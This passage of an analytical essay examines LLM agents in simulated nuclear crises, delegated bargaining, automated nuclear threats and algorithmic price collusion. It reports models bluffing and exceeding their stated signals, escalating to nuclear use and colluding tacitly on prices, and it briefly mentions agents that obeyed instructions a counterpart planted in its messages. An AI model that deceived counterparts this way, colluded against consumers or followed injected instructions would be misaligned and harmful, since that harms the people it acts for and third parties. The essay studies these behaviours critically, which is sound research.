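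Payne treats this as a case of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for bluffing. But GPT-5.2's last signal was an accurate warning that Gemini couldn't see before choosing its move, so the game didn't test whether the threat would have deterred Gemini.

### What the agents did with threats

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions after which he could observe the opponent's next move. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of those at or above the first nuclear strike. In a table in his appendix, the second figure is 14% (4 of 28 cases), and he doesn't explain the difference. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applied the 25% figure to the use of nuclear weapons, but Payne's count starts much lower, with an announcement that such weapons are "under consideration".

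Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" worked about as well. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of these 285 threats (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34, and their success rates were almost the same.

No agent chose any of the eight conceding options. The mildest option any agent chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7% of the total. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but that figure covers every action from the first nuclear strike upwards, including two options that are threats against cities. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes.

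The models differed in how well their signals predicted their actions.

| | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

Claude's average combines different results at low and high levels of escalation. When its action had a value below 200, it matched the signal 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, its action went further than the signal in 70% of cases, and above 500 in 60%. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. That may be right, but an action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal, and the ladder's values are unevenly spaced. An agent that announces sanctions (20) and then shells the border (60) counts as matching its signal, while one that announces a nuclear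 threat (350) and carries out a single strike (450) does not. If Payne used the same rule at every level, the spacing explains some of the apparent change in Claude's honesty.

GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak on the ladder rose from 175, where a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which is beyond a threat to destroy cities. Claude's wins fell from six of six open-ended games to two of six with a deadline.

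All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of these games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower action (950 in one, 725 in the other) and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about an imminent first strike. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this count and criticises Payne's design and interpretation of the accident rule. The rule can only raise an action, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident. The two GPT-5.2 cases therefore show little about what the model was willing to do, beyond the fact that it chose very high actions short of all-out war.

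### Where Payne sees the theory confirmed and contradicted

Payne still finds some support for strategic theory, specifically for Schelling, in how the models wrote about commitment. Claude discussed commitment explicitly in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini also treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns. Schelling had argued that a party can gain by seeming too reckless to be deterred by threats.

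He finds support for Kahn because the agents treated the first nuclear strike as a special threshold and the side more willing to escalate tended to win. The third theorist is Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how leaders misread each other. When the agents underestimated an opponent, they did so by 135 to 179 points on average. None of them told an opponent that an escalation had been an accident, and opponents treated accidental escalations as deliberate.

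The models' written reasoning is weak evidence for any of this. They learned from text that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy, so we should expect them to mention credibility when playing a nuclear-armed leader. Payne notes that in open-ended games GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. The agents' choices are better evidence, and he thinks they count against deterrence theory. Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down, agents that believed each other's threats could escalate faster, and no agent conceded anything, however badly it was losing.

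Payne also reports that nuclear superiority didn't help GPT-5.2 in open-ended games, where it had 57% of the two sides' nuclear power and lost every game to the other models. This is a problem for theories that explain outcomes by military strength, as he says, but deterrence theory predicts it. GPT-5.2 could do enormous harm, so h was large, but its opponents had learned to expect restraint, so c was close to zero.

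### What the rules rewarded

The agents had no way to reach a negotiated settlement. A game ended when one side gained enough territory, when one side surrendered, when both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, or when time ran out. An agent could propose terms in its public statement, and one of the concession options included proposing a ceasefire. But the agent that proposed the ceasefire lost territory if the other side did anything more aggressive that turn.

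Fearon's bargaining range exists only if fighting leaves the two sides worse off overall, but Payne's program scored the agents on territory, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. If both agents order a limited nuclear strike, each loses roughly 23% of its conventional forces that turn, but neither gains territory because their actions are equal. If both return to their original positions, no territory changes hands either. The final score can differ between these two outcomes only if the lost forces affect later turns.

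Conceding is even less attractive under these rules. An agent that makes a symbolic concession (−5) while its opponent stays at the status quo (0) loses a little ground because its action is lower. The scoring therefore gives an agent that wants to win no reason to concede, so Payne's most striking result partly reflects his rules. *Trigger-Happy AI?* similarly argues that the models were following the rules of a zero-sum game.

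The same rules weaken the evidence for Kahn. If the program gives territory to whichever side escalates further, the side more willing to escalate will tend to win, whether or not Kahn was right. The scoring also counted a threat against cities as only 350 points until one side had carried out a nuclear strike or gone straight to all-out war, so an agent that wanted full value for such a threat had a reason to strike first.

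Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, which was weaker in the tournament than in reality. Schelling's brinkmanship works because war would ruin both sides. In the tournament, both agents were ruined only if they chose all-out war on the same turn, and an agent that chose it alone could win outright before the other responded. In terms of the formula, the harm behind a nuclear threat was mostly the risk of losing territory, and the way to avoid that loss was to escalate.

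The scenario descriptions pushed in the same direction. One warned leaders that they would lose their allies if they backed down. The first-strike scenario told both sides that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4 of that scenario, which was more or less what the text recommended. Given the same text, Claude noted that the intelligence might be wrong and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions.

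The rules can't explain everything, because Claude and Gemini differed in this way under the same scoring. GPT-5.2 also played under that scoring, and it still held back in open-ended games while it lost. Payne notes that his code never states what a leader should maximise, so the models had to decide how much to value territory. The tournament is fairly good evidence that different models treat the same crisis differently, but much weaker evidence that they refuse to compromise, because it never offered them a compromise worth accepting. Payne didn't have people play the game, so we don't know whether they would have conceded anything either.

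### Whether the counts measure deterrence

Payne reports that opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear actions, but not how often they did so after ordinary conventional ones, so the figure is compatible with deterrence working, failing or backfiring. If the conventional rate were 10%, nuclear action would have more than doubled the chance of de-escalation. If it were 40%, nuclear action would have made de-escalation much less likely.

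Payne's way of counting success is also a problem. For the 285 conditional threats, he groups opponents who stayed at the same level with those who escalated, and together they make up the remaining 73%. But a deterrent threat is meant to stop the other side from going further. If a state was about to launch a nuclear strike and kept to conventional war because of a threat, the threat worked, yet Payne counts it as a failure. His claim that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance may be true, but it doesn't follow from these numbers.

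Making an opponent back down is compellence, which Schelling expected to be harder than deterrence. Payne makes a similar point when he describes nuclear escalation in the tournament as working mainly through compellence, because it won territory without making opponents back down. A low rate of backing down therefore roughly matches Schelling's expectation.

A deeper problem with judging deterrence from crises, including real ones, is that successful deterrence often leaves no crisis to count. For example, 100 states might each want to seize a neighbor's territory. Ninety believe the neighbor's threat and do not attack. The other ten attack, and eight of them refuse to withdraw when threatened again. A historian who studies only the crises will find that threats failed in eight cases out of ten, although the original threat stopped 90 of the 100 states. The ten that attacked cared most about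 the territory or doubted the threat, so they would be hard to persuade to withdraw.

Every game in the tournament began in a crisis, with one state already assigned the role of aggressor, so the agents never had the chance to be deterred from starting one. Deterrence is also hard to identify within the games. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne calls this mutual passivity, but it could also be mutual deterrence, in which each side held back because it expected the other to respond. The count of de-escalations would be the same in either case.

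Only one of the agents' 658 choices was a deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. Fear of retaliation might explain that, but so might safety training. Payne suspects that training explains GPT-5.2's restraint but admits that outsiders can't prove it.

Selection can also make deterrence look stronger than it is. Payne points out that the world has had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and that we can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use. The nuclear taboo might be weaker than its record suggests. This is a reasonable warning about the history, but it doesn't make the tournament a better measure of how often threats work.

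### Small samples and deadlines

The claim that credibility can speed up a war rests mainly on the three games in which a model played itself. In Claude's game against itself, both copies had high credibility, reached the nuclear rungs on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Payne calls this a credibility trap, because each side believed the other's threats and escalated anyway.

The other two games don't fit this pattern. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high credibility, but they reached the lowest nuclear rung on turn 6 and stayed there for the rest of the 40 turns. The two copies of Gemini had low credibility and went nuclear on the first turn, sooner than either of the credible pairs. The games also used different scenarios: Claude's was about a rising power challenging a declining one, GPT-5.2's was about keeping allies, and Gemini's was a race for minerals with a deadline. With only one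 game per model, the evidence would be weak even if the three results agreed.

The deadline result is stronger, though it still rests on 12 games. If we shuffled GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses at random, all four open-ended games would be losses only about 3% of the time. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline, so a change of opponent can't fully explain the result.

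However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines were about scarce minerals, a standoff over territory, the survival of a government and an imminent nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 might have been responding to the higher stakes, the more aggressive wording or the time limit. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate these, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make timing the likely cause. He says GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. His claim should be tested with this kind of comparison, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

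Even if the deadline was the cause, the change would fit deterrence theory rather well. A state that is losing slowly can wait and hope for something better. On the last turn, waiting means certain defeat, so the state has much more to gain from a risky step, and the same threat may no longer deter it. GPT-5.2's reasoning in the minerals game was similar. It described a nuclear strike as extremely dangerous but the alternative as certain defeat. A human leader in that position might reason the same way, which is one reason strategists worry about cornering an opponent.

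### What a better test would need

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a published response to the tournament, calls it thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. Another objection, made in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, is that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this, and he is more concerned about models that advise officials on how a rival will respond. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which builds on his simulation, says AI's main effect is in how it helps people think about escalation.

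A model used as an adviser mainly needs to judge how an opponent will respond to a threat. The models' forecasts in the tournament sometimes failed badly just before a sudden escalation, which is some reason for concern. In the standoff scenario, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. An official who relied on Claude's forecast would have been badly misled, whether or not the models follow deterrence theory.

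The tournament is inconclusive as a test of deterrence theory, but better tests should be possible. A researcher could stop a simulated crisis at a given turn, make many copies of it and deliver a threat in half of them, which can't be done with a historical case such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Comparing the next moves would supply the missing base rate, and cases where the threat kept an opponent from escalating would count as successes. The rules would also need to let the two sides agree on a division and make nuclear war harmful to the side that starts it. Tests that ask a model for one decision at a time, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* of 2026, don't show how a crisis develops once the other side responds. Payne has put his code and results online, so other researchers can change the rules and run the games again.

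## The view that delegation itself changes the bargain

One commitment Schelling described is sending a negotiator who has no authority to concede. If the supermarket in the strawberry sale sends a buyer who may not pay more than $920, and the grower knows it, the grower can only take $920 or lose the sale. This works even if the buyer is neither clever nor patient, and even though the supermarket would have paid up to $1,000.

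On this view, what a principal commits itself to by delegating matters more than how its AI agent reasons. The view is compatible with equilibrium theory, which economists use to work out what delegation does. They add a move before the bargaining starts, in which a principal picks an agent and gives it a mandate. Whether that move changes the deal depends mostly on how much of it the counterpart can see.

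### A mandate to refuse less than 60

The usual example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a whole-number split of 100, and a receiver accepts or refuses it. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. A receiver who cares only about money accepts anything above zero, so the proposer offers 1 and keeps 99.

Now suppose the receiver leaves the reply to an agent and tells it to refuse anything less than 60. If the proposer sees this instruction, it offers 60, because that leaves it 40 and any lower offer would leave it nothing.

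If the proposer can't see the receiver's instruction to its agent, it bases its offer on what it expects the instruction to be. Suppose it expects the agent to accept anything, and so offers 1. If the receiver secretly raises its floor to 60 or 90, the offer is still 1, the agent rejects it, and the receiver gets 0 instead of 1. The receiver therefore has no reason to set a floor, and the proposer's expectation is correct.

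But the proposer might expect a floor of 60 and offer 60. A receiver whose hidden mandate sets that floor then gets 60 and can't do better by changing the mandate. So a hidden mandate can work if the proposer already believes in it, but writing one doesn't create that belief.

### Public and secret contracts

Economists usually study delegates who work for pay, so the principal commits itself through the agent's contract. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that public contracts can even help both sides at once. Take two growers who each earn 3 if both keep their prices up and 1 if both cut them. A grower that cuts alone earns 5 and leaves the other with 0, so both are tempted to cut. Suppose each publicly promises its sales agent a bonus only if the firm earns at least 3. As long as the rival keeps its price up, an agent earns the bonus without cutting. If one grower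 switched to a contract that rewards price cuts, the other's agent would see that its own bonus was out of reach and would have no reason to hold back. (A competition authority might take an interest in such contracts.)

Michael Katz published the main objection in the same year. As *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) summarises it, a game with delegates has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game without them if nobody outside can see the contracts. In a Nash equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing only its own plan. The growers' price game has only one such equilibrium, in which both cut their prices. If their contracts are secret, each grower will pay its agent to cut, so the delegates make no difference. Most real contracts are secret, so Katz's result casts doubt on much of the applied work on delegation.

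The ultimatum game is different because it has many Nash equilibria, including one in which the proposer offers 60 and the receiver would refuse anything less. When the receiver plays in person, economists normally rule out this equilibrium, because a receiver who was offered 1 would take it. An agent with a fixed mandate would refuse that offer. Katz's result therefore leaves some room for secret delegation to help, and *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which it does. The benefit depends on whether the principal instructs the agent or gives it incentives, on whether the game may be repeated, and on how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

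A floor can benefit the receiver even if the proposer is unlikely to see it, provided the proposer would otherwise offer very little. Suppose the proposer sees the mandate with probability p, and offers 1 unless it sees a floor. A receiver with a floor of 60 gets 60p on average, while a receiver with no floor gets 1, so the floor is worth having if p is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. If the proposer would instead offer 40 without seeing a floor, the receiver gives up a certain 40 for an average of 60p, which makes sense only if p is above two thirds.

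Koçkesen and Ok study a case in which the proposer knows it is facing an agent but can't see the agent's contract. In their example, the proposer can offer the receiver either $1 or $5 out of $6. A receiver who plays in person gets $1. The receiver can instead pay to have an agent play, under either a tough contract that rewards refusing $1 and accepting $5, or a weak contract that rewards accepting either offer. The proposer does best by offering $5 if it thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least 80%.

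The proposer has a reason to think so, because a receiver who hired a weak agent would end up with $1 minus the cost of hiring, which is worse than playing in person. A receiver who hires an agent has therefore presumably chosen the tough contract. Game theorists call this kind of inference forward induction, because it treats an earlier move as evidence of what a player intends to do next. Koçkesen and Ok use a related restriction on what the proposer may reasonably believe, and prove that delegation is profitable in a wide range of games if hiring is cheap enough. In the example, hiring has to cost less than $4 in total.

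### Changing the mandate after an offer

Their proof also assumes that the principal and the agent can't renegotiate once the game has started. If they can, even a mandate that everyone can see may be worthless.

If the proposer offers 21 in the earlier example with a visible floor of 60, the agent has to refuse, which would leave the receiver with nothing. If changing the mandate costs 20, the receiver would rather change it, accept the offer and come out 1 ahead. A proposer who foresees this offers 21. The receiver still ends up with 1, as it would have without an agent, because the cost of changing the mandate uses up the extra 20 that the proposer pays. If changing the mandate costs nothing, the proposer offers just 1. In this example the floor holds only if changing it would cost the receiver at least 59.

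Koçkesen and Ok therefore limit their conclusion to settings in which renegotiation is costly or restricted. Schelling's delegate, who has no authority, is in a strong position only while those who have it are hard to reach or unwilling to respond.

### Experiments with human delegates

When people play the ultimatum game, they often refuse offers below 20% of the total, and about half of proposers offer an even split. Proposers therefore have something to gain from delegation, whereas in theory they have nothing to gain because they already get nearly everything.

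Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they chose to or were required to. This may be because people are less inclined to punish a stingy offer when it comes through someone else. Commitment can't explain the result, because the proposer moves first and the offer is final with or without a delegate.

The result for receivers matters more for the theory. When receivers delegated without the proposer seeing the contract, their share fell, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok's argument predicts the opposite, since a receiver would have little reason to pay for a weak delegate. Forward induction takes a fairly sophisticated opponent, and these proposers apparently didn't reason that way.

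Proposers don't always gain from delegation either. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had principals hire their agents in a competitive market, and the agents' offers were more generous than those the principals made themselves. They attributed the conflict with earlier studies partly to the receiver's power to refuse and partly to how the agents were paid under their contracts.

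Agents can also become tough through selection. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which one side decided how much money to give the other, who could not refuse. Principals could choose agents by their past decisions, and agents earned a fixed fee each time a principal chose them. In the first rounds the agents made little difference. Over time principals switched to agents who gave less away, and the amounts fell toward zero without principals having to tell agents to be selfish.

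Tight mandates also cause failed deals. In an experiment by Schotter and colleagues, described in the same 2022 paper, the share of negotiations ending without a deal rose from 6% when people bargained face to face to about 15% when they used agents whom they could instruct only once. The main cause was the limit the principal set. Whether the agent earned a fixed fee or a commission mattered little, because principals with fixed-fee agents set tighter limits to compensate.

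In the 2022 paper's experiment, the agent had no stake in the outcome and the proposer could set a maximum or minimum offer. Agents treated the limit much as they treated a plain statement of what the proposer wanted, and moved their offers toward it. Deng and colleagues' language models did the same. In both cases, an agent given only a limit may settle close to it, even though the principal meant it only as a bound.

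Commitment through a delegate also requires the other side to respond to it. When two firms each choose how much to produce, theory predicts that owners will pay their managers a bonus for sales. A manager with such a bonus produces more, and a rival who knows about it should produce less. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) found that owners rarely chose the bonus. They were right not to, because the managers in the experiment didn't react to unequal contracts as the theory predicts.

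### AI agents as delegates

None of these studies used language models, so applying them to AI agents is inference. An AI agent's mandate is mostly a prompt, which the counterpart normally can't read and the principal can easily rewrite between offers. That puts the agent in about the worst position the theory allows, though this wouldn't apply to programs that read each other's code. If a grower's agent writes that it isn't authorised to go below $960, the buyer's agent has little reason to believe it. The limit may be real, or the grower may have instructed the agent to claim one.

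People do falsely claim to have delegated decisions. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an ultimatum game in which proposers could hand the decision to a third party, but receivers couldn't check whether they had. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but said the third party had. A firm could do much the same by choosing a low offer itself and blaming its software.

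Using an AI agent isn't a convincing sign of toughness either. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, the only reason to hire an agent is to gain an advantage in bargaining, so hiring one reveals something about the contract. But firms use AI agents because they save labour and time. A supplier dealing with a chatbot learns only that the buyer has thousands of suppliers, which it probably knew already. It may even expect the chatbot to be soft, as Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers expected of human delegates. There is some evidence for that expectation, since the splits in Liang and Xu's experiment were close to even and GPT-4o was generous in the chip game.

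A counterpart may find it easier to learn which model an agent uses than to see its prompt. In Liang and Xu's supply game, the buyer's share varied widely from one vendor's models to another's. A seller that had seen such results and knew the buyer's model could adjust its offers before the talks began. The buyer would then have a reason to choose a model known to be stubborn. This resembles the case in which the proposer sees the mandate with some probability p, since the counterpart can partly predict the agent's behavior from the model's test results without knowing the prompt. If principals also pick whichever model has earned them the most, as the principals in Hamman's experiment picked their agents, the popular models could become harder bargainers even if no one asks for that.

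An AI agent may be a good commitment device, even though its prompt is easy to edit, when nobody will review the other side's appeal. Suppose a small supplier wants another $300 from Walmart and the chatbot's preset limit prevents it. A manager could change the limit in a minute, but somebody would first have to read the supplier's message and consider the case. If that would cost Walmart more than the contract is worth, the supplier is facing Schelling's delegate and has nobody else to appeal to. The commitment comes from the principal's inattention, so it would presumably disappear on a contract large enough to interest a manager. Where a human expert approves each agreement, as at Maersk, somebody is already looking at the deal and can change the terms.

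A counterpart may also be able to change the agent's behaviour without involving the principal, by including instructions in its messages to the agent, as some agents did in the MIT competition. An agent that follows such instructions is a poor commitment device whatever its mandate, because the counterpart can renegotiate with it directly.

### Handing a nuclear threat to a machine

States have much more to gain than firms from a delegate that can't back down. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, and a machine that launches automatically makes the threat more credible because nobody has to decide whether launching is wise.

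The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once a person had switched it on, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a bunker, so a human delegate still made the final decision. Dead Hand was also meant for retaliation, which is a more credible threat than a nuclear attack in support of an invasion.

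Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation would make the second kind of threat more believable. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when it detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. (They say that Russia has made no pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, while Jensen and colleagues' count of seven states includes it.)

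In both versions, British and American intelligence confirms that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, it also confirms that the system is running. The survey therefore measures the effect of an automated threat once the target knows it is real, which is equivalent to a floor of 60 that the proposer can see.

They ran the survey three times, twice with samples of the public and once with Members of Parliament (MPs). Each member of the public read only one version, and they compared the answers of people who had read different versions. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so each MP read both versions in random order.

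| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher |
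| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when he kept control. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42% and 47%, whether Putin or a computer controlled the threat.

The second survey left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might well have an override. Belief in the threat still rose, but the effect on yielding was no longer statistically significant, though it was in the same direction. We would expect this if an override weakens the commitment, but the two surveys' results may also differ by chance.

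*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the preprint of the study, also includes an ambiguous threat that never explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons. Explicit threats, whether automated or under human control, were more credible and more effective than the ambiguous one. Automated threats also made the public more hostile to Russia and more willing to pay for defence than ambiguous threats did, but no more so than explicit threats under human control.

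### Believing a threat and yielding to it

Among the public in the second survey, automation made the threat more believable but did not clearly make people more willing to yield. MPs thought Russia about equally likely to use nuclear weapons whether or not a machine was in charge, but they were less willing to cross the line when one was. According to deterrence theory, automation should work by making the target think the threatener is more likely to follow through, but it seems to have deterred MPs without having that effect.

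Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their 39% estimate when it applied to an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down when faced with something unprecedented. The second explanation has little to do with Russia's credibility, and the effect it describes would fade as automated threats became familiar.

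Reading both versions may also have shown the MPs which comparison the researchers cared about. But if they had been trying to give the expected answers, they would probably have rated the automated threat as more believable too. With a sample of 117, the study could have missed a small difference in how believable the MPs found the threats. Their result on yielding is the most worrying in the study because MPs' votes matter more than the public's opinions in a real crisis, but it comes from the smallest sample.

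### Accidents and bluffs

The public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake, and there is some historical support for this view. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it up the chain of command. If a system launches automatically on warning, no officer can make that judgment.

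The accident figures also make the gain in credibility look smaller. A government deciding whether to cross the line cares about how much crossing adds to the danger. Suppose someone thinks that, with Putin in control, the chance of nuclear use is 40% if NATO crosses the line and 10% if it doesn't. Adding the first survey's average effects of automation raises these to about 52% and 23%. Crossing the line then adds 29 points of risk, compared with 30 when Putin is in control. Automation has raised the estimated risk whether or not NATO crosses the line, but it has given NATO no more reason to comply. Schelling insisted that a threat must come with an assurance that the target will be safe if it complies, and a system prone to accidents weakens that assurance.

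Schwartz and Horowitz see it differently. In a contest of brinkmanship, fear of an accident might itself persuade the target to back down. That is reasonable if backing down ends the crisis and Russia then switches the system off. If the system stays on, those who gave in remain exposed to the same accident. Either way the risk falls on Russia too, since NATO might retaliate without waiting to find out whether the launch was a mistake. (Payne's agents, who never explained their accidents, had the same problem.)

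A real threatener would also have to convince the target that the machine exists. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an essay about the study, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state is very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation brings an advantage in bargaining, states have an incentive to claim to have automated without doing so, to get the benefit without the danger. A public announcement puts the leader's reputation at stake, and spies may find out the truth, but neither is as convincing as the confirmation that survey participants received.

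They argue that a reasonable chance that the system is real may be enough to make a target consider backing down. The example with a probability p of seeing the mandate partly supports this, since even a small p can justify a floor when the alternative is very poor. But they also call the measured effects "meaningful but modest", and those came from people who had no reason to doubt that the system was switched on. Doubt would probably make the effects smaller.

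The system in the survey launches a weapon according to a fixed rule and does not bargain. It is valuable as a threat because nobody can talk it out of launching. A language model that negotiates for a state would be almost the opposite, because it can weigh a new argument or accept a compromise that its principal hadn't thought of. These abilities make it a better negotiator, but a counterpart who knows about them has less reason to believe that the agent can't concede.

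## Whether threats restrain agents that act for firms

Firms can threaten each other with much less than nuclear war, and some of their threats cost little to carry out. A buyer can threaten to walk away, which is believable if it has a better offer elsewhere. A seller can threaten a rival with a price war, cutting its price until both earn little. A buyer or seller can threaten a lawsuit, which would cost both sides legal fees. Firms that depend on the same resource, such as a fishery, can threaten to use it up. Researchers have studied price wars far more than the other three, mostly in simulated markets where the agents can't put a threat into words.

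### When a price war keeps prices high

Suppose two growers sell strawberries in the same town and set prices once a week. If both keep prices high, each earns 10 a week. A grower that undercuts the other takes most of the customers and earns 16 that week. If the other responds with a price war, each earns 6 a week from then on.

With a discount factor of d, keeping the price high forever is worth 10/(1 − d). Undercutting once and then living with the price war is worth 16 + 6d/(1 − d). A grower therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

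10/(1 − d) ≥ 16 + 6d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 10 ≥ 16 − 10d, so d must be at least 0.6. A grower with a discount factor of 0.5 would undercut, because undercutting is worth 22 to it and keeping the price high is worth 20.

A two-week price war is enough to deter undercutting. At a discount factor of 0.9, it costs the undercutter 4 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 6.84, which is more than the 6 it gained. One week would cost it only 3.6.

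This threat can be credible, unlike the supermarket's threat to boycott lettuce. Suppose that in a price war each grower charges the price that earns it the most that week, given the other's price. Neither could then earn more by backing out alone, so carrying out the threat costs nothing extra. Economists call the price in such a war the competitive price, and they call the price that would earn the two growers the most together the monopoly price. Sellers who stay above the competitive price because they expect retaliation for cutting prices are colluding tacitly, even if they never speak to each other.

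### Forcing an algorithm to undercut

The best-known evidence that software can learn this predates LLM agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two programs set prices against each other using Q-learning. In this method, a program estimates the long-run profit from each price. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the estimate after seeing the result. The two programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, usually after hundreds of thousands of periods.

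High prices alone don't prove that a threat restrains the programs, because the programs might not have learned that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled and forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. In most cases, prices had returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

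The programs also priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory and so couldn't punish anyone. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, their extra profit dropped from over 80% of the maximum possible to 16%. Both results are what we would expect if the threat of retaliation kept prices up, which for these programs means only that they had learned a low estimate of the payoff from cutting prices.

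Later work makes the finding look less general. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that such programs also start price wars after a rival raises its price, which nobody would want to deter. Some settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those too. The price wars may therefore be a reaction to any surprise. They still make undercutting unprofitable, so a rival that understood them would not undercut, but they are less like a threat against a particular action.

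Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a different learning algorithm in the same kind of market. Punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of his simulations. His programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. That is fast for this literature, but 50,000 periods would take nearly six years at one price change an hour.

### Price wars between language models

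LLMs don't need that training, because the text they learned from already includes a great deal about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested, and rose further when the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability than when it included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

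To find out whether fear of a price war played a part, the researchers searched the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. They then reset the simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. The price rose by about 0.04 on average, for a product that costs 1 to make. Erasing the original notes might itself have affected the price, but inserting a sentence about undercutting in the same way lowered it by about as much, so the sentence's content seems to matter.

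The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on its rival's previous price. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by about 0.01 under the prompt that led to higher prices and by about 0.002 under the other. Calvano and colleagues' programs responded far more strongly. An average over ordinary price movements could hide a strong response to a large cut, but these estimates give little reason to think that undercutting would have been unprofitable. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent using one prompt with an agent using the other, the one that priced lower earned more. Its rival charged less than it would have against a copy of itself, but this didn't deter the lower-priced agent from undercutting it.

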